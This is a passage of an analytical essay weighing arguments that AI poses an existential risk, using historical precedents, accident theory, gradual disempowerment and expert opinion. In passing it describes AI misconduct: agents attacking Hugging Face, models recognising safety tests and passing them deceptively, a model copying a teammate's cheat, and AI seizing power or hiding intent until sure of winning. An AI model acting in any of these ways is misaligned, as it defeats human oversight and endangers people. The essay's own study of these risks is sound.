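Engineers at Three Mile Island had drawings of every pipe, but AI developers have no equivalent for a trained model, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well, without anyone choosing what each number does. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes the argument that people have mostly developed technology by understanding its mechanisms, that systems built without that understanding are more likely to do things nobody wanted, and that the results could be catastrophic if such systems are powerful.

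They also give two counterarguments. The first is that people have often used things they didn't understand, especially from biology. Doctors recommended aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. But medicine also shows how much caution this ignorance requires, since companies now have to test new drugs on a few people before selling them to millions. Such testing works less well for AI models that can recognise a test.

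The second, more serious counterargument is that ignorance may make accidents more likely without making them large enough to threaten humanity. This counterargument also applies to Perrow's theory.

By Perrow's standards, AI models are extremely complex. How tightly coupled they are depends on how people use them. A developer that finds a fault in an unreleased model can take another month to fix it. Agents working on the internet leave much less time, and nobody could have followed the 70,000 messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged around the time they attacked Hugging Face. But people can add slack to a fast system. On 6 May 2010, partly because of automated trading, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. An automatic five-second pause in one important market steadied prices there.

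AI companies could easily copy some practices from aircraft carriers, such as letting junior staff stop a launch and rewarding people who report mistakes. Other practices depend on doing roughly the same job for decades. A carrier crew knows which disasters to rehearse, but AI companies replace their main product every few months and keep discovering new ways for it to fail.

Layers of checks give much less protection when a single cause can defeat them all. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous model in ten. If they fail independently, one dangerous model in a thousand will get past all three. If 2% of dangerous models also recognise all three checks as tests and so pass them, about 21 in a thousand will get through. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled almost all the backup generators.

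### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, then quit in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the problem is the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He added that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable.

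Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage.

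Perrow would have found this an odd choice of model, since he wanted to abandon nuclear power and used it as his main example of a technology that no amount of backup could make safe. Robinson's view is closer to that of the Berkeley researchers, and some evidence supports him. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from mishaps, and no commercial reactor in the country has melted down since. But those operators had a reactor design that hardly changed and a regulator that could shut them down.

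Robinson is one former employee, and people who leave a company in protest are not a random sample of its staff. But Robinson wrote OpenAI's safety reports, and so was in a good position to see how the company made launch decisions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the same week, which suggests that its checks can stop a launch. Robinson's complaint is about the failures that such checks miss, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

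None of this comes close to showing that an accident could end humanity. The melted fuel at Three Mile Island stayed inside the plant. An existential catastrophe would also have to be beyond repair, and Perrow's theory gives no reason to expect that. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class accidents as a "risk amplifier", which makes other dangers more likely and more severe, and that seems about right. The theory is a good reason to doubt a developer who promises that a dangerous system will never escape, but a separate argument is needed to show that the escape would be fatal.

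### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe without any accident. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
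3. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough from what people want, people will be unable to command resources or change the result, and may even struggle to stay alive.

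The second step is the most original. Employers who need workers have to pay them, and how the workers spend their wages shapes what other businesses produce. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also needs people to enforce its orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The regime fell within months. Automated police would hold back in such a situation only if someone had designed them to.

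Countries that depend on oil give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens' work less. Many of them are autocracies that buy off or repress their people. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. But even Norway needs its citizens to staff its schools, courts and army.

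Culture has a similar hidden safeguard, because a belief that made its followers starve or stop working would usually die out with them. If AI systems produced and passed on most of a culture, harmful ideas could spread without relying on healthy people.

The fifth step matters because people normally use one system to correct another. They vote for laws that restrain companies, or strike to pressure a government. These remedies would weaken together if AI replaced human work in all three systems at about the same time.

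### Owners, rebels and other replies

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they will still own things. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. The invented example below shows what this could mean in an economy of ten people who share wages equally. One owns 80% of the capital, and the other nine share the rest.

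| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 200 |
| Income from wages | 60 | 0 |
| Income of the main owner | 38 | 160 |
| Income of each other person | 6.9 | 4.4 |

People still receive everything the economy produces, which matches the prediction in the reply. But nine out of ten are about a third poorer, even though the economy has doubled in size. A tax would easily fix this if this majority still had enough influence over the government to get one.

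The reply accepts that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated, and objects only to the idea that everybody would lose them. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies might number a few dozen. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would know what was coming, and they are few enough to agree on how to prevent it. This is a strong point against universal disempowerment, but it is less reassuring about existential risk, because a few dozen people with permanent control over everyone else would resemble the entrenched regime that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined.

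Another objection is that the scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time. Very misaligned AI might seize power, which is the older worry, and well-aligned AI would help people solve the remaining problems, including alignment itself. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But the author also tried to build the best case for the paper and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, about 20 companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and wastes some resources on worthless aims. People who adopt it get ahead of those who don't, and then come to believe that nothing is wrong with it.

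In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the paper leaves out how people would fight back. Jedlička argues that the feedback in such scenarios always makes things worse, as though society would slide towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. But people form movements, win elections and sometimes reject a technology. This opposition may come long before AI is powerful enough to justify it, because people react to what they expect. Jedlička even suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could cause greater upheaval than the AI itself.

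This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but resistance works best while the people resisting still have something to withhold. A strike by workers whose jobs AI has already taken puts no pressure on anyone. Opposition would therefore have to come fairly early, but a gradual process gives people no obvious day on which to act, even though they have plenty of warning. Jedlička's account isn't necessarily reassuring either, since a violent conflict over AI could do great harm.

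### The child monarch

Grace and Young compare people surrounded by advanced AI to a child monarch, who has official power but finds it hard to use because the advisers are so much more competent. Henry VI, for example, became king of England in 1422, before his first birthday. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes a modern version from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many apply, and the child can't distinguish an honest candidate from a dishonest one who interviews well.

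Henry VI's childhood went better than one might expect. The lords refused to let his uncle, the Duke of Gloucester, rule as regent. They governed through a council whose members watched one another, and gave Henry power when he was about 16. England lost nearly all its land in France and fell into civil war only after he took over. So rival advisers can protect a weak ruler. But the lords held their lands and titles under the crown, and they knew that Henry would grow up. AI advisers might have no comparable stake in keeping people in charge, and people may never catch up with them.

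On the other hand, people can test thousands of copies of an AI, study its internal workings and retrain it, none of which a child king could do to a duke. AI Impacts also mentions that people don't usually lose power by owning software that is better than they are at something. A driver who lets a navigation app choose the route still chooses the destination and will notice if the app gets it wrong. This works because drivers can judge the result the same day. Voters who let an AI design their pension system might not know for 40 years whether it had served them well.

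### How much people have handed over

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published an unusually specific measure of how much coding it delegates to AI. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About one change in eight therefore needed no human steering or contribution.

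The 88% figure is good evidence that people were still involved in the work at one of the companies best placed to automate it. It doesn't show that people keep 88% of the control. A programmer who designs a change and one who nudges an AI back on course may both count as steering, and the remaining 12% could be trivial corrections or important decisions. Each change can also get less human attention while the percentage stays the same. If AI triples the number of changes and the company hires no more reviewers, each change gets a third of the attention.

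In November, a public argument followed about how far delegation should go. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

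Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction between giving AI tasks and letting it govern is sensible, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how the first could turn into the second. Suppose a welfare office lets AI assess claims, then write the guidance for difficult cases, then draft new rules based on those cases. Each of these is a task, and nobody votes to let AI govern. A better test might be whether officials could still take the work back, which becomes harder once nobody in the office has assessed a claim for ten years.

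*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This may be true if the AI is well aligned. But an office that can still take its work back can recover if it has misjudged the AI's alignment, so it makes sense to give up that ability last.

### Why companies have not ended humanity

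Large companies are rather like the AI systems people worry about. They are much more capable than any individual, they seek influence, and they pursue profit, which is an imperfect proxy for what people want. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the standard argument for AI risk and finds that most of it still works. Yet few people expect corporations to destroy humanity. Grace concludes that anyone who makes the argument about AI has to explain how AI differs from corporations.

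Companies have done great harm. They began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and workers who made it died of lead poisoning the following year. Society took almost a century to correct the mistake, and Algeria, the last country to ban leaded petrol for cars, did so in 2021. The table lists what has kept companies in check, with an assessment of whether the same things would restrain AI.

| Limit | How it restrains companies | Would it restrain AI? |
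|---|---|---|
| Human staff | Employees can refuse orders, resign or tell the public | Only if developers train AI systems to refuse and report |
| Law | Courts can fine companies, jail managers and seize assets | It would restrain the owners, as long as they can control the AI |
| Rivals | Customers can leave, and competitors expose one another's faults | Partly, but rival systems may share the same flaws |
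| Speed | Big decisions take months, so others have time to react | Not unless people impose delays |

Robinson's resignation is an example of the first limit. A company that ran on copies of one AI model would have no equivalent of Robinson unless it had built one, which may be possible. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying a teammate's cheat. But a developer would have to want such behaviour, whereas human employees have consciences whether or not their company wants them to.

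Legal penalties only deter those who have something to lose. An AI with no money or freedom of its own has no reason to fear a fine or prison, so its owner has to face the penalty instead. That should be enough to make careless owners take more care, but it would not help if the owner had lost control of the AI. Enforcement also takes effort, and a company with thousands of AI lawyers could find loopholes faster than a regulator could close them, unless the regulator had AI lawyers too.

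Of the ways people keep institutions in check, competition may carry over best to AI. Grace and Young suggest that people could track which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users, much as they do with companies. This works only if the systems differ. If most of them descend from a few models, they may all make the same mistake, and AI inspectors built on those models may miss it.

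The comparison between companies and AI is weakest on speed, because governments and the public usually restrain companies after harm has begun. They had nearly a hundred years to deal with leaded petrol. An AI system that could make and carry out a year's worth of corporate decisions in a day would leave them far less time, so they would need to put restraints in place beforehand.

The comparison with companies therefore shows that an imperfect goal and superior ability are not enough to cause catastrophe. It is a much weaker reason to expect AI to be safe, because several of the limits on companies depend on their being slow and staffed by people. Companies could lose those limits by automating, and they would still pursue profit.

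## What historical precedents show

Companies are a fairly reassuring precedent for AI, because they are powerful and have not ended humanity. The arrival of humans is a much more worrying precedent. Humans took control of a planet full of animals stronger than they were, and many of those animals are now extinct.

### The second species argument

The AI researcher Richard Ngo centred *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) on what he called the "second species" argument. Intelligence lets people organise complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species. If AI systems become better than people at the tasks this control depends on, and don't obey them, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

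Ngo's detailed version has four premises: people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, it will pursue large-scale goals on its own, those goals will conflict with what people want, and it will gain control of humanity's future. Ngo thinks there is a significant chance that all four will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

Others use the comparison more as a quick way to explain the worry. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects several versions. Carlsmith's is "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", though he says the logic is far from airtight. Russell calls his the gorilla problem. Bostrom asks why chimpanzees haven't switched humanity off, and answers that people foresee threats and plan around them.

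Chimpanzees and gorillas still exist, but people largely decide what happens to them. Their situation is a precedent for disempowerment, and precedents for extinction have to come from other animals.

### What happened to the largest animals

About 50,000 years ago, every continent except Antarctica had many kinds of very large animal, such as mammoths, giant ground sloths and a marsupial the size of a rhinoceros. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). Very few species of small animals and plants died out. The large animals died out at different times in different places.

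| Place | When the large animals disappeared |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | Mostly 60,000–40,000 years ago |
| The Americas | From 20,000–15,000 years ago to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago |

People reached these places in roughly the same order. Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause. The main alternative explanation is climate change, but large animals had already survived many equally harsh ice ages. Relatives of the elephant lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through repeated swings in climate, and then vanished from both.

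*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) reaches the same conclusion by comparing countries, but it isn't an independent check because Svenning worked on that study too. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the past numbers of 139 surviving large species from their DNA and finds that 91% of them declined, in a pattern that fits the spread of humans better than changes in climate.

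The North American extinctions are the most disputed. By the end of the last ice age, at least 37 genera of large animals, about 80% of the total, had disappeared from the continent. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used radiocarbon dates to estimate how many people and large animals lived there between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. Animal numbers fell when the climate cooled but did not correlate with human numbers. Archaeologists have also found few sites where people killed these animals. Using the same data, Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had earlier linked three cases to hunting and five to climate. Pelton and colleagues objected that nobody has accurate population measures for those years, and Stewart,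 Carleton and Groucutt (2022) published a reply.

Humans probably caused most of the large-animal extinctions worldwide. Cooling in North America can't explain why New Zealand's giant flightless birds vanished 600 years ago, soon after people arrived. Hunters could also have exterminated slow-breeding animals without becoming numerous or leaving many kill sites. If hunting had reduced a population of 100,000 mammoths by 1% a year, about 60,000 would have remained after 50 years, and an old hunter might not have noticed much change. After 1,000 years, about four would have remained.

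The extinctions are therefore good evidence that a more capable species can destroy others without meaning to, though not that it does so quickly. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, which analyses 659 dated fossils, estimates that Australia's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived.

Africa and southern Asia lost fewer large species than other regions. A common explanation is that their animals had evolved alongside human hunters and learned to avoid them. People are also getting used to AI gradually, which may help, but they have had far less time than African animals, which adapted over hundreds of thousands of years.

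### Intelligence, culture or cooperation

The comparison with humans' dominance over other species carries over to AI only if AI would have whatever made humans dominant. The simplest explanation is intelligence, but AI Impacts points out that elephants are much cleverer than moths and haven't dominated them in any sense. Intelligence didn't protect elephants from people either. Their group once lived across most of the world, and only three species survive.

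Humans' power over other animals is better explained by their ability to pass on what they learn than by individual intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time people lived in small groups without farms or cities, though their brains were about as large as ours. Their power grew as they accumulated knowledge and became able to work together in larger numbers. A modern person alone in a forest would still be in more danger from leopards than the leopards would be from that person.

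If culture and cooperation made humans dominant, AI may be well placed to gain the same advantages. Some people object to the second species argument because a single clever machine would lack a culture of its own, but AI systems already learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Ngo expects their ability to learn from each other and to copy themselves to matter too. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, whereas a person takes twenty years to educate.

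A stronger objection is that gorillas didn't make humans and had no influence over what people would want, while developers choose how to train AI and can test it before release. Human aims have greatly affected other animals. Europe's grey wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s, although people became no less powerful in that time. Svenning and colleagues attribute this recovery, and that of other large animals there, to people's greater tolerance. The second species argument therefore needs Ngo's third premise, that the goals of AI will conflict with ours, and the history of other species can't establish it.

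### Conquest by better-equipped societies

Conquests are a closer comparison in one way, because the losing side could think, negotiate and plan. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa.

The Spanish had steel, guns and horses, but they also had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés. Smallpox broke out in Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed many of its defenders, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Atahualpa had just won a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Later, the British East India Company conquered much of India with armies of mostly Indian soldiers.

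An AI might find allies as Cortés found the Tlaxcalans. Governments and companies have rivals, and some would accept its help without asking what it would do afterwards. The Tlaxcalans kept special privileges for centuries, but Spain ended up ruling them too. Smallpox has no obvious counterpart, since an AI doesn't carry germs to which people lack immunity. It might design some, but whether it could depends on biology, and the fall of Tenochtitlan is no evidence either way. Because disease contributed to the Spanish victory, the conquest is weaker evidence of what superior technology can do.

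Most conquered peoples survived. The population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80% or more in a century, mostly through disease, yet about 1.6 million people still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. AI Impacts uses this general pattern as a counterargument, arguing that powerful countries may control weaker ones but don't wipe them out, and that most colonies eventually became independent.

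However, conquerors usually wanted to keep people alive as workers and taxpayers. Native people fared much worse where settlers wanted only land. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British arrived in 1803. By 1847 fewer than 50 remained in the government's settlement, though others survived elsewhere and have many descendants. An AI that could run its own factories would have as little use for human labour as the Tasmanian settlers had for Aboriginal labour.

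The eventual independence of colonies also offers limited reassurance about AI. Mexico took 300 years to gain independence, and descendants of the settlers led much of the struggle. Colonised peoples could learn to use the same weapons and run the same kinds of government as their rulers, but people might never catch up with an AI in this way.

The most famous conquests also make small forces seem to win more often than they do. Two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba led about 110 similarly armed men to the Mexican coast. Maya warriors killed about half of them, and Córdoba died of his wounds. Conquest is therefore reasonable evidence that a small, better-equipped group can sometimes take control of a much larger one, but much weaker evidence that the winner will kill everyone.

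### Large changes and large risks

A third argument from history is that AI will change the world greatly, and that great changes tend to bring great risks. Ngo's weak version is that AI will be at least as big an economic change as the industrial revolution and will therefore affect the long-term future. The researcher Ben Garfinkel noted that this isn't enough to make AI safety worth working on, because people must also be able to influence the result. Someone who foresaw the industrial revolution in 1750 might have found no useful way to steer it. Ngo guesses that AI will be easier to influence, since it will develop faster and fewer people will hold power during the change.

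Electricity is only one harmless counterexample, so it can't refute a claim about what tends to happen, but it does show that size alone is a weak sign of danger. A calculation makes this clearer. Suppose that one new technology in 10,000 causes an existential catastrophe, that one in 20 changes the world greatly, and that only those can cause a catastrophe. Then learning that a technology will change the world greatly raises its risk twentyfold:

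(1/10,000) / (1/20) = 1/500

This is a big increase, but the result is still only 0.2%. A technology almost has to have a large impact to cause a catastrophe, so checking for large impact helps rule out trivial technologies. But it can't produce a high estimate unless the estimate was already fairly high.

AI Impacts' objection that AI is many technologies also applies to electricity. If electricity includes everything that needs electric power, it includes the factories that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, which makes it look less harmless.

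### False alarms and ignored warnings

People have often warned that new technologies were dangerous, and critics of regulation have long complained of needless scares. Hansen and Tickner checked this complaint in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

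A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the risk didn't exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
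| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize.

The study's figure of 4 false warnings in 88 is not a reliable measure of how often warnings are false. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, but the study did not include it in the four because no government restricted the vaccine. That exclusion makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but not for someone who wants to know how far to trust warnings. The study counted acid rain as a real danger because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, so a warning could greatly exaggerate a danger and still count as real. The 88 cases are also ones that critics chose to complain about, not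 a sample of all warnings.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the review for calling many highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Some of the undecided cases may also turn out to be false alarms. In 2024, Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed research for the World Health Organization and found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

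The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can still be reasonable. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. President Ford chose to "gamble on the side of caution" and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

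The flu pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a similar loss, its $135 million cost was justified on financial grounds alone as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 2%. Ford's advisers had good reason to think the chance was higher, though they paid too little attention to dissent, including a British study in which the virus caused only minor symptoms. Heeding the strongest warnings about AI would require a far greater sacrifice, because halting progress towards superintelligence for decades could mean giving up cures and wealth as well as avoiding the danger.

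People have also ignored many warnings for too long. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Leaded petrol took almost as long to ban. Hansen and Tickner say that all the case studies in the agency's first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, were of this kind. The editors invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

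These cases are evidence that institutions can be slow to act on good warnings, particularly when the dangerous activity is profitable. They are weak evidence on whether AI could cause extinction, because neither asbestos nor saccharin threatened humanity's survival. Closer comparisons are rare. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and in 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider in case it made a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could answer both fears with calculations based on well-tested theories, but nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what goals an advanced AI will have.

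### How the reference class changes the answer

Someone who wants a number from history can use a rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician:

chance that the next case is a catastrophe = (catastrophes so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2)

The rule assumes that every rate of catastrophe from 0% to 100% is equally likely before any cases are considered. The table applies the rule to AI in three ways.

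| What AI counts as | Past cases | Catastrophes | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology that transforms society | 10 | 0 | 1 in 12 (8%) |
| An invention | 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,002 (0.1%) |
| A more capable species, from the point of view of the largest plant-eaters | 57 | 46 | 47 in 59 (80%) |

The three answers all use the same rule, but they range from 0.1% to 80% because they use different reference classes. The figure of ten transforming technologies is also arbitrary. Someone who counted farming, writing and steam power as one technology each, but split electricity into the telegraph, lighting and motors, could easily reach twenty, and the chance would then fall to 1 in 22.

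None of these figures deserves much trust. The 57 species of plant-eater weren't independent cases, because the same people hunted many of them. The first two figures come mostly from the rule's starting assumption. With no cases at all, the rule gives a 1 in 2 chance that the first technology ends the world, which is absurd. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000, as confidently as if they had already seen about 1,000 harmless cases, would move only to about 1 in 1,010 after ten more. The list of past technologies also leaves out any that people decided not to build, so a clean record may partly reflect earlier caution.

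The exercise still helps show what people disagree about. A person who says "people always panic about new technology" has put AI in the second row, and one who talks about gorillas has put it in the third, but neither has given a reason for the choice. A good reason would explain how AI resembles the other cases in that row, for example in whether it acts on its own or only when somebody uses it.

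### What survivors cannot observe

History also contains no human extinctions, because if one had happened, nobody would be here to write about it. Every past warning of human extinction must therefore look like a false alarm to anyone who can check, however good it was.

Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a civilisation that develops ten powerful technologies. If each technology has a 10% chance of destroying its makers, about 349 civilisations survive all ten. If the chance is 0.1%, about 990 survive. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet will find the same record of ten technologies and no extinctions.

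Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. Some would say that their survival favours the lower risk, because survival was more likely if the risk was low, with a likelihood ratio of 990/349, or about 2.8. Others would say that the ratio is 1, because historians were bound to find that humanity had survived, whatever the risk. Even on the first view, ten harmless technologies are fairly weak evidence against a risk as high as 10% per technology.

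Survivors can, however, see disasters that stopped short of extinction. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and no technology has killed a tenth of humanity at once. If technological disasters came in all sizes, we would expect several terrible but survivable ones for every one that killed everyone. The absence of such disasters is some evidence that technologies don't often cause extinction. This evidence doesn't apply to a danger that has no smaller versions, such as an AI that behaved well until it was sure of winning.

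A long enough record of survival can still set a limit on some risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, considered natural causes such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and anything else that our ancestors also faced. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is:

P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000 a year, since a risk that high would have given humanity only a 10% chance of surviving that long. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and using its whole history lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

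Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether survivorship could have misled them, since the risk might have been high and our ancestors very lucky. They found that this possibility changes the limits only slightly. If extinction usually came quickly, most of the few species that lasted long enough to develop science would have done so early and would have a short past, but our past is long. The argument fails only if developing science always takes close to 200,000 years, with almost no room for luck, which they find implausible.

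This result is careful, but it is no guide to the risk from AI because the limit covers only dangers that existed throughout the period. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no such guarantee for nuclear war or climate change. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same 10% standard, surviving that long rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 2.8%, and hardly anybody thinks the risk is that high. There is no record of survival alongside AI that surpasses people at nearly everything.

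The result does answer the argument that AI is unlikely to cause extinction because extinction is so rare. Extinction from natural causes is very unlikely in any one century, so a new danger could easily be much larger than all the natural ones combined. This isn't evidence that AI is such a danger.

### Whether intelligence endangers its owner

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), the philosopher David Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. People lived without farming for about 290,000 years, then took another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and have never put themselves in danger.

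Klotz adds evidence from other animals. Mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. When an asteroid wiped out about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small animals with varied diets did best, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. From this Klotz concludes that even a well-aligned AI could be dangerous, because it could still change the world in ways whose consequences it couldn't foresee.

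The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair, because they are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is one species. Primates, the group that includes humans, have existed for tens of millions of years. Klotz also concedes that we notice the simple creatures that survived and overlook the many that died out. A species can also ruin itself without general intelligence. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they needed in winter. Three years later 42 were left, and the herd eventually died out.

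The larger problem is that Klotz has only one example of a species with general intelligence, and it hasn't gone extinct. Laplace's rule would give the next such species a 1 in 3 chance of destroying itself, but that number comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption. Humans have invented weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, which shows that general intelligence can create new dangers for the species that has it. But one species whose history isn't over is too little evidence to estimate how often those dangers are fatal.

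Intelligence also removes dangers. People have eradicated smallpox, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Klotz accepts that this is the best objection, but replies that people seem to create existential risks faster than they learn to control them. That may be true of the past century. But natural risks are so low that preventing them can't offset even a modest new risk, so the case for safety has to depend on how well people control what they build.

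## Expert opinion as evidence

Estimates based on history vary widely depending on the reference class, so many people ask AI researchers how worried to be. Thousands of researchers and forecasters have given a probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer is below 1% in some groups and at least 10% in others.

### When an expert's belief is evidence

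If a structural engineer inspects a bridge and calls it unsafe, that is good evidence, because the engineer understands bridges and would have been much less likely to give the warning if this one were sound. A second engineer's warning adds a lot if they did their own inspection, but not if they only read the first engineer's report. Engineers have also assessed enough bridges for other people to check how often they are right.

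AI researchers meet these conditions only in part. They know how training works and what it has achieved, but this knowledge is little help in predicting how governments would respond to a dangerous AI or whether people in remote places would survive. Neither they nor anyone else has a track record of predicting human extinction. Many researchers also haven't studied the arguments about risk. In one survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. Researchers also read one another's work and the same news, so a thousand of their opinions are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones would be.

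### What researchers and forecasters answered

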